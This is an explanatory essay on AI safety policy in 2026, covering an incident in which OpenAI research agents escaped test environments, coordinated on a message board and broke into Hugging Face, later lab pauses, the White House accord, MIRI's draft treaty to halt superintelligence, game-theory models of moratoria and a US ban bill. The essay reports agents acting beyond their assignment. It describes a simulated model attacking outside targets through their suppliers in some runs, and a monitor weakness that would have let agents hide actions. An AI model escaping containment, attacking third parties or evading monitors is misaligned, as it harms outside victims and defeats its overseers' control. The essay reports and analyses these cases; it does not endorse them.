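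OpenAI could have stopped the tests at any time, but it didn't know that it should. In late May, one of its teams had seen agents using a message board and getting onto the internet, but the people who dealt with an outage on 5 July did not know the significance of this. They accidentally wiped the board while repairing the service, then restarted the tests. The agents had a new board by 8 July. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July without knowing who was behind it, and OpenAI's own alarm did not go off until 19 July. Wiener's comparison with ataxia fits this well, because the off switch worked but the signal came too late. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* quotes Clement Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, as strongly believing that OpenAI had no malicious intent.

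On one reading, the incident was a case of carelessness, and the remedy is to switch on OpenAI's existing safeguards. OpenAI had not applied the safeguards it uses for its commercial products, and it found afterwards that its standard setup can make a model over a hundred times less prone to such break-ins. It also says that its monitoring system, had it been running, would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face.

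I don't think that is enough, though it would help.

OpenAI reported these figures itself, and the outside investigators had agreed not to examine the safeguards or the remedies. A hundredfold reduction is also less reassuring when there are many agents. If it had applied equally to the 700 agents in the attack, seven would still have joined, and one was enough to find a way in and tell the others. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) concludes that AI companies can no longer guarantee that agents will stay inside their test environments.

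The unreleased research model did most of the hacking, but other models have behaved similarly. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, put a pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra into a simulated network with OpenAI's cyber classifiers switched off. According to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026), the model completed an unrequested attack on targets outside its assignment, through their software suppliers, in 29.2 per cent of runs. The older GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3 per cent. These were simulations without the product's full safeguards, so they don't show how often customers would see such attacks. They do suggest that greater capability alone won't keep a model within its task.

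### Pauses and a shelved model

OpenAI called the July incident a "warning shot" and paused reinforcement learning, the phase of training that rewards a model for successful actions, on its latest models intended for release. The pause lasted two weeks, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), and the company held back its largest planned run until 28 August. In the meantime, it moved staff to security and alignment and isolated its test environments more strictly. It also began to require monitoring of its stronger models' written reasoning whenever they used tools in training or tests. After a severe alert, staff are now expected to halt the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm.

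Anthropic, whose models had broken into three organisations during tests, took similar steps. It reported in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026) that it had halted external cyber evaluations and paused its riskier reinforcement learning environments for several weeks.

In September, despite OpenAI's new measures, one of its research models used a configuration error to get limited internet access, and OpenAI paused the training of its most capable models a second time. It then had teams of agents try to break out of their restricted environments, fixed the flaws they found, cut off internet access and resumed training on 1 October, as The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports. In a pilot review, METR and Redwood had meanwhile found further weaknesses, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of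 actions from the monitors. OpenAI told them it had patched all the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified this.

In late September, OpenAI also held back a finished model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it wasn't as good as the company wanted at "staying within scope and authorization", a phrase quoted in Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). This shortcoming closely resembled what had gone wrong in July.

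By December, nearly everything had resumed. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November. InfoCity's *OpenAI представила флагманские модели GPT-6.2 Astra и Sol* (2026) reports that OpenAI rates the model's cybersecurity risk as "critical", and that it is the company's first public model rated "high" for its ability to speed up the development of new AI. Anthropic had put its newest model, Claude Fable 5.2, on general sale at $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens, a fifth less than its predecessor. OpenAI charges the same for GPT-6.2 Astra.

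The pauses may well have made the models safer, but there is little sign that they delayed frontier AI development by more than weeks. Each company stopped to repair a particular fault and restarted when it judged the repair good enough. A pause to let alignment research catch up would have to last much longer, and no company has tried one.

### Why one company cannot easily slow alone

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which commits the company to safeguards as its models improve, used to include a pledge to pause development if the safeguards were inadequate. Anthropic dropped the pledge in February 2026. Under the new version, it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors, as Semafor reports in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). In June, Anthropic called for a pause that all participants could verify.

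The two positions are consistent, though a critic might see only a company escaping an awkward promise. Suppose two equally advanced companies each value a long joint pause at 4 points, after subtracting lost sales from the benefit of reduced danger. If neither pauses, each gets 0. A company that pauses alone loses 5, because its customers leave while its rival keeps building the dangerous models.

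Whether verification is enough to sustain a pause depends on what the rival gains by continuing. If it gains 2, it would rather join the pause, which is worth 4, so each company will stop once it can verify that the other has stopped. If the rival gains 6, it does better by continuing whatever the other company does. Verification would then only reveal the cheating, and somebody would have to punish it. Anthropic's call for a verifiable pause makes most sense if its rivals are in the first situation, but nobody knows whether they are.

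Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei published a plan on 12 September in the essay "We Must Pace the Frontier". ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (2026) lists its three steps: companies would let third-party evaluators work inside them, the industry would coordinate the pace of progress, and governments would cooperate globally. Anthropic committed to the first step unilaterally, and Altman promised OpenAI would match it.

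The companies began with outside evaluators because a developer that lets them in gives up some privacy and risks some embarrassment but loses few customers. The developer can also benefit, as when METR and Redwood's review found weaknesses that OpenAI had missed. Coordinating the pace of development is much harder. Competitors who agree to hold back products may break antitrust law, and the agreement would achieve little if one strong developer stayed out. Evaluators could tell each company whether the others were keeping to an agreement, but they can't create one.

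### The case against slowing

Trump has rejected a slowdown. iDNES.cz's *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* (2026) reports that he does not share the fear of losing control of AI and says nobody can slow its development. China has not agreed to slow down either, although the US and Chinese governments agreed in September to hold a dialogue on AI.

The best argument for this position is that if models can find thousands of unknown flaws in the world's software, a country wants its own defenders to have the best models first. Slowing American developers doesn't slow anyone else, and it shortens the head start that Project Glasswing was meant to provide. OpenAI expects many other companies' models, including open-source ones, to reach comparable capabilities soon. A Chinese official could make the same argument about American models, and with more urgency, since the United States has shown that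 it can cut off foreigners' access overnight.

This is a good argument against slowing alone, but a much weaker one against slowing together, since neither side needs a head start over a rival that has also stopped. It also assumes that the country that builds the model controls it, but in July American agents attacked an American platform, with no foreign rival involved.

Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, implied in September that the industry had no need for a general slowdown, and pointed out that Meta had delayed its own Muse model over safety and security concerns, as ETV Bharat reports in *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026). On this view, a developer should hold back a model when it finds a problem with it, but stopping every other model as well would give up useful products without improving safety. OpenAI's treatment of GPT-6.1 Astra supports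 his view, since the company found a fault, shelved the model and released a successor within two months.

Withholding a model or pausing its training relies on the developer to notice the fault and act on it. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed or failed to act on several signs before July. Delaying a release also doesn't stop a model from escaping during testing.

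Others suspect that the warnings serve the companies that issue them. Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) reports that Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection and competition agency, has warned against letting companies use safety concerns to lobby for rules that work as a "moat" against competitors. His suspicion is understandable. Anthropic calls for strong regulation, which it can afford better than a start-up can, and it decided which companies got Mythos first. Goldman's *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (2026) reports that when Anthropic released Fable 5, AI researchers and developers accused it of "secret sabotage" for covertly limiting some of the model's capabilities, and it backed down. Covert limits are hard to defend as a safety measure because users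 can't contest them or tell whether they are meant to hold back competitors.

Still, a warning can be true even if the company giving it profits from it. Hugging Face reported the break-in before OpenAI admitted any part in it, and METR took no payment for its investigation. Suspicion about companies' motives is a good reason for governments to test the models themselves and to write rules that apply to large developers, including those asking for them, but it is a poor reason to assume that there is no danger.

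### The White House accord

The US government responded to the summer's incidents by asking the companies to supervise themselves. On 29 September, Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which now owns the developer of the Grok models.

The accord is one page long. As Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) and Baker Botts summarise it, each company promises four layers of control:

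- internal controls that monitor models in training and in use, covering cyber, biological and chemical dangers, and that keep them from getting into systems where they have no business
- an internal team that checks whether these controls work and fixes them if they don't
- an external auditor that assesses the controls independently
- an independent committee of the company's board that reads the audit reports and makes sure that managers correct the faults

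These are sensible promises, and the first addresses what happened in July quite directly. If OpenAI had had a team checking that monitoring covered every test, that team might have noticed that the ExploitGym runs had none, and so might an outside auditor. But the four layers don't limit how capable a model may become or how fast a company may develop it. They also let each company write its own standards, so a company could pass an audit by meeting a low standard.

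Trump described the accord as "morally binding". Baker Botts notes that it has no formal enforcement mechanism. Each company's board committee can insist on repairs, but its members answer to the company's owners, and the people most exposed to an escaped agent may be neither owners nor customers. The company also chooses its own auditor, as it does in financial auditing, but the law punishes false financial accounts and the accord has no equivalent penalty.

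The government has other ways to pressure the signatories. The FTC is investigating several AI companies for possible unfair or deceptive practices, and a company that publicly promised controls it didn't have might be open to such a charge. The Commerce Department can reimpose export controls on Anthropic's models if the company breaks the commitments it made to Lutnick to get Fable 5 back. Anthropic's promises in the accord have no such backing. But export controls are a clumsy way to enforce safety because they target foreign access, and the agents in July escaped from a test inside an American company.

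Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, heads a Super Intelligence Force that Trump set up on 4 October to coordinate AI policy. He wants the government to be "the cop on the beat" and says a company is responsible if its product hacks someone. In MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026), he says the force is considering mandatory incident reports. One of his examples is a test in which Anthropic's agents submitted 20 incomplete visa applications to the State Department. The force has 120 days, until the beginning of February 2027, to make its recommendations.

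The companies met officials again in early December and agreed on dates, according to Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. By 31 December, they are to form their internal teams, hire their auditors and announce how they will put the controls in place. They have until 31 January 2027 to adopt minimum internal standards, and will "aim" to have their board committees meet by then. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra six weeks before the 31 December deadline.

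## A draft treaty to halt the development of superintelligence

The companies that paused training in 2026 stopped for weeks at a time to repair particular faults. Campaigners had asked for a longer pause in March 2023, when the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on risks from powerful technologies, published an open letter. The institute asked all AI developers to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months so that they and outside experts could agree on shared safety rules. If developers did not pause quickly, it wanted governments to make them. More than 30,000 people signed, including Elon Musk and Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, according to *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026).

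Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), did not sign. He replied in Time magazine with the essay "Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough. We Need to Shut it All Down" (2023). He granted that a six-month pause would be better than nothing, but he thought solving alignment could take decades. He also thought that if anyone built a superhuman AI under present conditions, everyone on Earth would most likely die. He called for an indefinite, worldwide stop to large training runs, with no exceptions for governments or militaries. Countries would track every AI chip sold, cap training compute and lower the cap as training methods improved. If someone outside the agreement built a large data centre for such training, he argued, the members should be willing to destroy it by airstrike.

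Six months is long enough to write a testing protocol, and companies have written many since, but nobody claims it is long enough to solve alignment. The letter was meant to let rules catch up with machines that companies would go on building, whereas Yudkowsky wanted nobody to build them until alignment was solved.

In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (November 2025), Scher, Abecassis and two colleagues at MIRI drafted a 15-article treaty for a coalition led by the United States and China. No government has adopted the draft, and they acknowledge that the political will for it does not exist yet.

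### The argument for a halt

Scher and colleagues' case for the agreement can be set out as six premises, each of which some critics reject.

1. Nobody knows how to align a superintelligence, and developers are not on course to find out before they build one. Training adjusts billions of weights automatically, so nobody can write a goal into a model by hand or read off which goal it has. Some researchers at AI companies are more hopeful, because they expect AI systems to do much of the alignment research.
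2. A superintelligence with the wrong goals could permanently take power from people and would plausibly kill them, on purpose or as a side effect. People who expect AI to take over much human work but leave the political order in place don't believe this.
3. Superintelligence could arrive soon, and nobody can predict which training run will go too far. Critics who would rather pause later assume that clear signs of danger will come in time.
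4. Even a 10 per cent chance of extinction is too high a price for having superintelligence sooner. The philosopher Nick Bostrom has argued that people alive today should accept a much higher risk.
5. A superintelligence built anywhere endangers everyone, so a halt has to cover every country. Leopold Aschenbrenner and others who want the United States to win the race think that American control would make superintelligence safe enough.
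6. The United States and China could agree on a halt and make other countries keep to it. Many critics accept the danger but expect one of the two to cheat.

If all six are true, no one may build superintelligence until somebody has solved alignment.

The evidence for the premise about alignment is that developers still fail at easier tasks. They cannot reliably prevent jailbreaks, and their models cheat on tests and lie to users. The attack on Hugging Face, which came after the draft, is another example. These failures show that today's training methods are unreliable, but not that alignment will take decades to solve. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that they don't fully defend the claim, and argue that when nobody knows how hard a problem is, governments should prepare for a long wait.

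They argue against relying on AI to automate alignment research, because a system weak enough to be safe probably can't solve the problem, and one strong enough to solve it is dangerous unless somebody has already aligned it. This is a good reason not to bet on automation, but it doesn't prove that automation will fail. Systems only slightly more capable than those people have already checked could help in small steps.

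The 10 per cent figure comes from expert opinion. Roussel and colleagues cite surveys of more than 2,700 AI researchers, in which between 38 and 51 per cent saw at least a 10 per cent chance of a disaster on this scale. Median forecasts for extinction itself are nearer 5 per cent. For someone who finds a 10 per cent risk unacceptable, 5 per cent is little better, because regulators of nuclear power plants act on risks hundreds of times smaller.

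### What the agreement would ban

The draft defines superintelligence as an AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Nobody can safely test for that, so the binding rules use training compute instead:

| Training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10^22 FLOP | No report or approval needed |
| Between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP | The developer reports it beforehand, American and Chinese inspectors must both approve it, and it may use only methods on an approved list |
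| Above 10^24 FLOP | Banned |
| Further training of a model that existed before the agreement, above 10^23 FLOP | Banned |

Under the draft, anyone who exceeds these limits without permission counts as trying to build superintelligence, even if they only wanted a better translation program. The agreement's technical body could grant exceptions for things like self-driving cars, medical technology and safety evaluations.

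The ban starts at the same level of training compute as the cap Miotti and Wasil proposed. DeepSeek's V3 used about three times that much in 2024, and Scher and colleagues estimate that 50 to 100 models had already passed the limit by mid-2025. People could keep using those models, since developers had published the weights of many. The separate limit on further training stops developers from evading the ban by improving an old model.

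The draft treaty limits compute because nobody can reliably predict what a model will be able to do before training it, though its drafters would have preferred to limit capabilities directly. They set the limit well below the level at which they expect danger, to allow for models that get more out of the same compute.

### Finding and watching the chips

A limit on training does little unless someone can check who is training what. The draft would make this possible by monitoring chips, since frontier training needs thousands of specialised ones that are expensive and hard to make. Any group of chips with more computing power than 16 H100s, a widely used Nvidia AI chip, would have to be in a registered facility open to inspectors. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. Owners could keep their chips, and large data centres could stay where they are.

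The number 16 follows from the training limits. Sixteen H100s running at half their theoretical speed in a low-precision number format perform about 1.6 × 10^16 operations a second. At that rate, they would take 7.3 days to reach 10^22 FLOP and two years to reach 10^24, the level at which training is banned. People with unregistered chips could therefore do small training runs, but a banned run would be impractical. A data centre with 100,000 H100s would reach 10^24 FLOP in under three hours.

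Inspectors would also have to distinguish training a model from running one. With today's methods, chips that train a model together exchange far more data than chips that run a finished one, so connecting them with slow cables would prevent training but still let them run finished models. Inspectors could also install cameras, measure electricity use and rerun samples of the work an operator had declared. If they couldn't verify what the chips were doing, the operator would have to switch them off.

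New chips would be fairly easy to track because few companies make them. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes about 90 per cent of the most advanced logic chips, and one Dutch company, ASML, makes all the machines that print their finest patterns. Existing chips would be harder to track. Article V gives countries 120 days to find and register every cluster above the limit, but the draft's timetable allows until the second year for the smallest clusters. The authorities would cover clusters of more than 10,000 H100s on the first day, more than 1,000 by day 10 and more than 100 by day 100.

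The United States and China would form the agreement's Executive Council and could later admit other countries to it. A member that suspected a hidden site could request a "challenge inspection", and the host country would have to let inspectors in within 24 hours. But the Council would have to approve each inspection by consensus, so the United States and China could each veto an inspection of their own territory. A veto would look suspicious, and the other country would still have its own satellites and spies, but it might have to act without being able to confirm its suspicion.

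### Limits on research

Counting chips alone would soon stop working. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year as researchers improve their methods. At that rate, it would fall a hundredfold in a little over four years, and sixteen chips could do in a week what now takes them two years. Inspectors would then have to look for dangerous training in offices and eventually in homes.

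The draft therefore bans research that would make general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train, as well as work on better AI chips and on ways to spread training over many small sites. Members could not fund, teach or publish banned research. AI research for a particular use, such as medical diagnosis or climate modelling, would stay legal as long as it didn't advance general abilities.

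To check this, officials would interview researchers, track where they work and place auditors in some organisations. Scher and colleagues estimate that leading AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical. Governments have restricted science before. Since 1946, US law has treated information about the design of nuclear weapons as secret from the moment somebody thinks of it, even if that person works outside government.

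But a nuclear bomb needs uranium or plutonium as well as know-how, and these materials are hard to get. Developing a better training method may take only a few people and ordinary computers, as Scher and colleagues concede. Inspectors can't detect that work by looking for power lines, as they can with a data centre, and the longer the halt lasts, the more it depends on nobody discovering such a method.

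### Enforcement and withdrawal

Countries outside the agreement would have to obey the ban too. Members would normally refuse to sell them AI chips or the equipment to make them. If there were credible evidence that any state was trying to build superintelligence, members would start with measures such as sanctions, visa bans and an appeal to the UN Security Council. As a last resort, or in an emergency, a member could sabotage the project through a cyberattack, seize the chips or bomb the data centre. The member would have to say publicly what it was attacking and what would make it stop, and it could not annex territory or overthrow the government.

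Scher and colleagues justify this by the right of self-defence in Article 51 of the UN Charter. That right applies if "an armed attack occurs", and lawyers dispute how early a threatened state may strike. Even the more permissive readings would have to be stretched to cover a training run in a country that never signed the agreement.

A member could withdraw with 12 months' notice, but during that time it would have to hand over or disable its large chip clusters and its chip-making equipment. After leaving, it could still face an attack if it tried to build superintelligence.

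### The off switch and the end of the halt

In an earlier paper, *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), Peter Barnett and Aaron Scher, who both worked on the draft, use the term "off switch" for the ability to halt AI development, as distinct from a halt itself. It consists of what governments would need to stop dangerous training quickly, such as a register of chips, access to data centres and the legal power to order a stop. The draft agreement doesn't use the term, but it provides for mechanisms inside chips that would let the Executive Council disable the chips remotely. Its commentary also suggests that American and Chinese officials could install "killswitches" in each other's clusters.

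A government that thinks a halt today would be a mistake could still support the chip register and the inspections, to make a later halt possible. MIRI's researchers think that having this off switch isn't enough, because nobody would know when to use it. Wiener's operator had the same difficulty with his machine. The technology isn't ready either. In late 2025, the researchers expected that chip controls able to withstand a competent hostile state would take another two to five years to develop.

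The draft's example of a path to the agreement has six stages, of which the first three mostly build the off switch:

1. The American and Chinese leaders issue a joint declaration on responsible AI, and their governments begin to track chips.
2. They set up secure lines between officials, report to each other in confidence on their most consequential systems, and announce large training runs in advance.
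3. They negotiate limits and test ways of verifying them.
4. The agreement takes effect and the halt begins.
5. Researchers and governments use the time to work on alignment, unemployment, misuse and the concentration of power.
6. The world builds superintelligence safely.

The draft treaty would postpone superintelligence. Scher and colleagues suggest lifting the halt once alignment researchers have a multi-year record of solving the problems they set themselves, experts agree that the methods work, strong controls on misuse are in place, and a single monitored project is ready to proceed carefully. The Future of Life Institute also called for a ban in its October 2025 statement, and included "strong public buy-in" among the conditions for lifting it.

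These conditions are difficult to meet during a halt. Researchers could study existing models, but methods that work on those might fail on a much more capable system. The halt prevents anyone from building such a system to test them, unless the technical body grants an exception. Relaxing the agreement also requires the consent of both the United States and China, so either country could keep the halt in place after the other was satisfied. Anyone who expects alignment to take decades will probably see this as a safeguard.

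### When a state would prefer a moratorium

Critics often say that no state would choose to stop, because each does better by racing whatever its rival does. Roussel and colleagues test this claim with a game between two states that want superintelligence. Their paper is a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, and two of its seven authors have posts at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a moratorium, but anyone can check the mathematics.

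One state, the frontrunner, may have a lead, Δ. If both states make the same choice, the frontrunner's chance of winning is

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−Δ/σ))

where σ measures technological uncertainty. With no lead, each state has a 50 per cent chance. With a large σ, even a big lead guarantees little.

Each state either pauses or races. The safety level s is the chance that a winner keeps control of its superintelligence. It is 1 for a state that paused and 0.85 for a state that raced, because the paper uses surveys of experts to put the risk of losing control at 15 per cent. Racing against a rival that pauses multiplies a state's odds of winning by e^B, where B = (1 − s)/σ. If s is 0.85 and σ is 0.1, B is 1.5 and the odds are multiplied by about 4.5, which raises an even chance of winning to 82 per cent.

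A safe win is worth 1. Losing to a rival that keeps control is worth 1 − W, where W is the winner's advantage. If the winner loses control, both states suffer a cost, C. The expected value for a state with safety level s₁, facing a rival with s₂, is

P(win) × [s₁ − (1 − s₁)C] + P(lose) × [s₂(1 − W) − (1 − s₂)C]

Suppose the states are level and bitter enemies, so that W = 1 and the loser gets nothing. With σ = 0.1, the formula gives these values for a state at three different costs of catastrophe:

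| The state's choice and its rival's | C = 1 | C = 4 | C = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both pause | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| It races, the rival pauses | 0.57 | 0.20 | −0.53 |
| It pauses, the rival races | 0.06 | −0.31 | −1.04 |
| Both race | 0.28 | −0.18 | −1.08 |

When losing control is only as bad as winning is good (C = 1), the critics are right. Racing gives a state a better result whatever its rival does, so both race and each gets 0.28, although each would get 0.50 if both paused. When C is 4, a state does best to pause if it trusts its rival to pause and to race if it doesn't, so inspections could decide the outcome. When C is 10, a state should pause even if its rival races, since racing would only add to the danger.

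The boundaries between these cases come from two formulas, in which P(lose) is the state's chance of losing when both choose the same. A state should pause alongside a pausing rival if

C ≥ W/(1 − s) × (1 − e^(−B)) × P(lose) − 1

and should pause even against a racing rival if

C ≥ sW/(1 − s) × (e^B − 1) × P(lose) − 1

For two level enemies, these come to 1.59 and 8.86. Milder rivalry lowers both. With W at 0.7, they fall to 0.81 and 5.91.

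The states' interests differ when one is ahead. If the leader would win 88 per cent of the time on equal terms, it should pause at any cost above 1.35, whatever its rival does. The rival should race against a pausing leader unless the cost exceeds 3.56. At a cost of 2, therefore, the leader pauses and the rival tries to overtake it. On this model, as long as China is behind, it would be harder to persuade to pause than the United States.

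Most governments would presumably rate human extinction as more than nine times as bad as winning is good, so the model seems to imply that they should already have stopped. They probably don't believe the risk is 15 per cent. The model is poorly suited to representing this doubt, because it ties the speed gained by racing to the risk taken. In the model, a state that thinks racing carries only a 1 per cent risk would lose hardly any speed by pausing, whereas a real moratorium stops development however small the risk is. If B stays at 1.5 and the risk drops to 1 per cent, the two boundaries rise to about 38 and 171. A government's willingness to stop therefore depends at least as much on how likely it thinks a catastrophe is as on how bad it would be.

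The model's pause is also less restrictive than MIRI's halt. Two pausing states get 0.50 each because one of them still builds superintelligence, and does so safely, while under the draft agreement nobody would build it for years or decades. At C = 4, a state should still prefer the halt to racing against a paused rival if it values the halt at more than 0.20, but the model doesn't show whether a state would value it that much.

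Roussel and colleagues argue that governments increasingly see loss of control over AI as damaging. They point to the 2023 letter, opinion polls, President Joe Biden's executive order on AI safety and the declaration that 28 countries signed at Britain's AI summit that year. These show concern, but none required a government to give up an advantage over a rival. Donald Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025.

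### Would countries keep to it?

The draft borrows a good deal from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which came into force in 1970 and has 191 members. The NPT probably kept the number of nuclear powers down. But India, Pakistan and Israel never joined and built nuclear weapons, and North Korea joined, left and built them too. The world has so far survived these failures, but on MIRI's premises it could not survive a single such failure of an AI treaty, so one that worked only as well as the NPT would not be good enough.

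Scher and colleagues reply that their draft is stricter, since it requires a member that leaves to give up its chips. They add that states have used force against nuclear programmes before. Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025, but Iran had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with. Nobody could bomb a data centre in China or the United States without risking a nuclear war, so the agreement between them would last only while each preferred it to a race.

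Training hidden in small clusters would be a limited problem at first. Clusters of fewer than 100 chips may be quite difficult to find, according to the draft. A hundred H100s could reach the banned level in 117 days, but the resulting model would be weaker than some that are already public. A run a thousand times larger would take them 320 years. The greater worry is a state that gathers smuggled chips in one place. Scher and colleagues think that between 100,000 and a million H100s have probably reached China illegally, and 100,000 could finish the larger run in four months. But a site of that size uses as much electricity as a small city, so satellites would probably spot its power lines and waste heat.

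Progress since 2025 has created a more serious gap in the draft. It lets people keep running existing models, on the assumption that the models of August 2025 could do little to advance AI research themselves. By November 2026, OpenAI was selling a model that it rated "high" for its ability to speed up AI development. If the agreement took effect now, inspectors would have to monitor what such models were working on as well as whether anyone was training new ones. According to the draft, this monitoring would be more invasive and might be impossible.

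### Who would hold the power?

An agreement that registers computers, approves training runs and tracks researchers would give governments powers they could abuse. A state could label a dissident's software project as banned research, or use its list of AI experts to decide who may leave the country. Penalties could also be harsh, as the commentary suggests that countries might explore treating the deliberate pursuit of superintelligence as a crime against humanity.

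Scher and colleagues answer that the present course is worse. If a company built an aligned superintelligence, perhaps one to ten people would control the most powerful technology in history. They also propose narrow legal powers, openness and protection for whistleblowers, including asylum abroad. The comparison with the present course is fair, but it will persuade only people who expect superintelligence soon. To anyone else, the halt introduces new surveillance powers now to prevent a concentration of power that may never happen.

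The draft also concentrates power in the United States and China. Either American or Chinese inspectors could refuse a mid-sized training run by a hospital in Brazil, and Brazil would have no vote on the Council. If the United States bombed a data centre, it could veto a Council finding that it had acted wrongly. Other countries might accept this in return for safety and access to chips, but they would be trusting the two countries that had done most to create the danger.

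### What people would give up

The draft's supporters acknowledge that a halt would mean giving up useful AI and would impose costs on industry. The American Enterprise Institute, a think tank that favours free markets, objects that a pause by one country would "hand an enormous advantage to China". A worldwide halt would avoid that problem but still delay whatever good superintelligence might do, possibly beyond the lifetimes of many people alive today.

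Bostrom takes this cost seriously in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026). He compares developing superintelligence to risky surgery for a disease that will otherwise kill the patient, the disease being old age. Suppose people have 40 more years to live on average without superintelligence, and 1,400 if it succeeds and cures ageing. The larger figure is roughly what they would get if their yearly chance of dying stayed at 1 in 1,400, about that of a healthy young adult. If p is the chance that superintelligence kills everyone, launching it gives more expected years of life when

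1,400 × (1 − p) > 40

which is true for any p below 1 − 40/1,400, or 97.1 per cent. The arithmetic is correct, and age hardly affects it. For a child with 75 years left, the limit is still about 95 per cent.

But this sum compares launching now with never launching, while the draft proposes to launch later. Suppose the risk is 20 per cent today and ten years of research would halve it. Launching now gives 0.8 × 1,400 = 1,120 expected years. If 8 per cent of the people now alive died during the wait, waiting would give about 0.92 × 0.9 × 1,400 = 1,159, plus most of the ten years themselves. Waiting is better in this case, but would be worse if the risk stayed above about 14 per cent. Bostrom's fuller models include safety progress of this kind, and under many assumptions they favour developing the technology quickly and then pausing briefly before deploying it fully. They give little support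 to a halt of several decades, which many people now alive would not survive.

Bostrom's sum deliberately leaves out people not yet born, because he is asking what would be best for people who already exist. If humanity lasted another 10,000 years with 100 million births a year, a trillion people would be born, and extinction would prevent all of those lives. Someone who counts those lives will accept a long delay for a small reduction in risk.

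It also overlooks differences among living people. It assumes that everyone would get the cure, including people who can't get ordinary medicine today. And it treats a person who would refuse a gamble on her children's lives the same as one who would gladly take it, although a launch would expose both to the same risk.

### What the United States and China have agreed

Actual diplomacy is much more modest. After a summit in Washington in September 2026, Trump and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, agreed to set up a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for the two governments to contact each other about AI incidents. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, notes that it was unclear what would count as an incident or what each side would have to tell the other.

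The channel could still help if AI agents from an American test broke into a Chinese power company. Beijing might take the break-in for a deliberate attack, and Washington would need a quick way to explain. In The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, the researcher Christopher LaRoche calls such a hotline "a step in the right direction". In the same article, Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a think tank, calls an arms control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely" for the foreseeable future. He also says Trump's confidence in the American lead makes him more willing to talk, which fits the model's prediction that the frontrunner has more reason to hold back.

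Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Before the meeting, US treasury secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. The main result he announced afterwards was an understanding that people must be involved in major military decisions, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. The details of the incident channel had still not been settled on the day of the meeting, as Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA para manter a IA* reports.

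Xi called for the two countries to work together to keep AI under human control. Trump told the Asia-Pacific summit in the same city that the United States opposed any "globalist" regulation of AI and would not allow it. Trump also said both leaders wanted regulations, according to Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*. He may have meant national rules, but MIRI's draft would impose the kind of international control he rejected in his speech.

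The two governments have begun parts of the first two of the draft's six stages. Their leaders' understanding on military AI resembles the joint declaration in the first stage, and their incident channel resembles the secure line between officials in the second. The second stage also includes announcing large training runs to each other, which the governments have not agreed to do. The limits on training come in the fourth stage.

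US and Chinese policies on chips make the later stages harder. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department tightened its limits on China's access to advanced AI chips, including those that Chinese companies rent in data centres abroad. Bessent said China was ordering few of the chips it could still buy because it was trying to build its own supply chain, and that it was probably many years behind. If China succeeds, inspectors will no longer be able to track nearly all the world's advanced chips from a few factories. Meanwhile, American supporters of a halt have turned to national law, with a bill called the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act.

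## The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in the United States

Bernie Sanders, an independent senator from Vermont, and Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, presented the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 23 September 2026. It would permanently ban superintelligence and pause the development of other advanced AI until a new federal department wrote safety rules. Developers would then need the department's approval to deploy an advanced model. Sanders was the first prominent American politician to call for an outright ban, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). He announced the plan on 3 September, the day OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra.

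### From petition to bill

The bill's central demand comes from the Statement on Superintelligence, which the Future of Life Institute published in October 2025. The statement calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until the public strongly supports it and scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and controllably. Nobel laureates, faith leaders and some of the founders of modern AI research signed it. The statement sets no time limit, unlike the institute's 2023 letter, which asked for a six-month pause.

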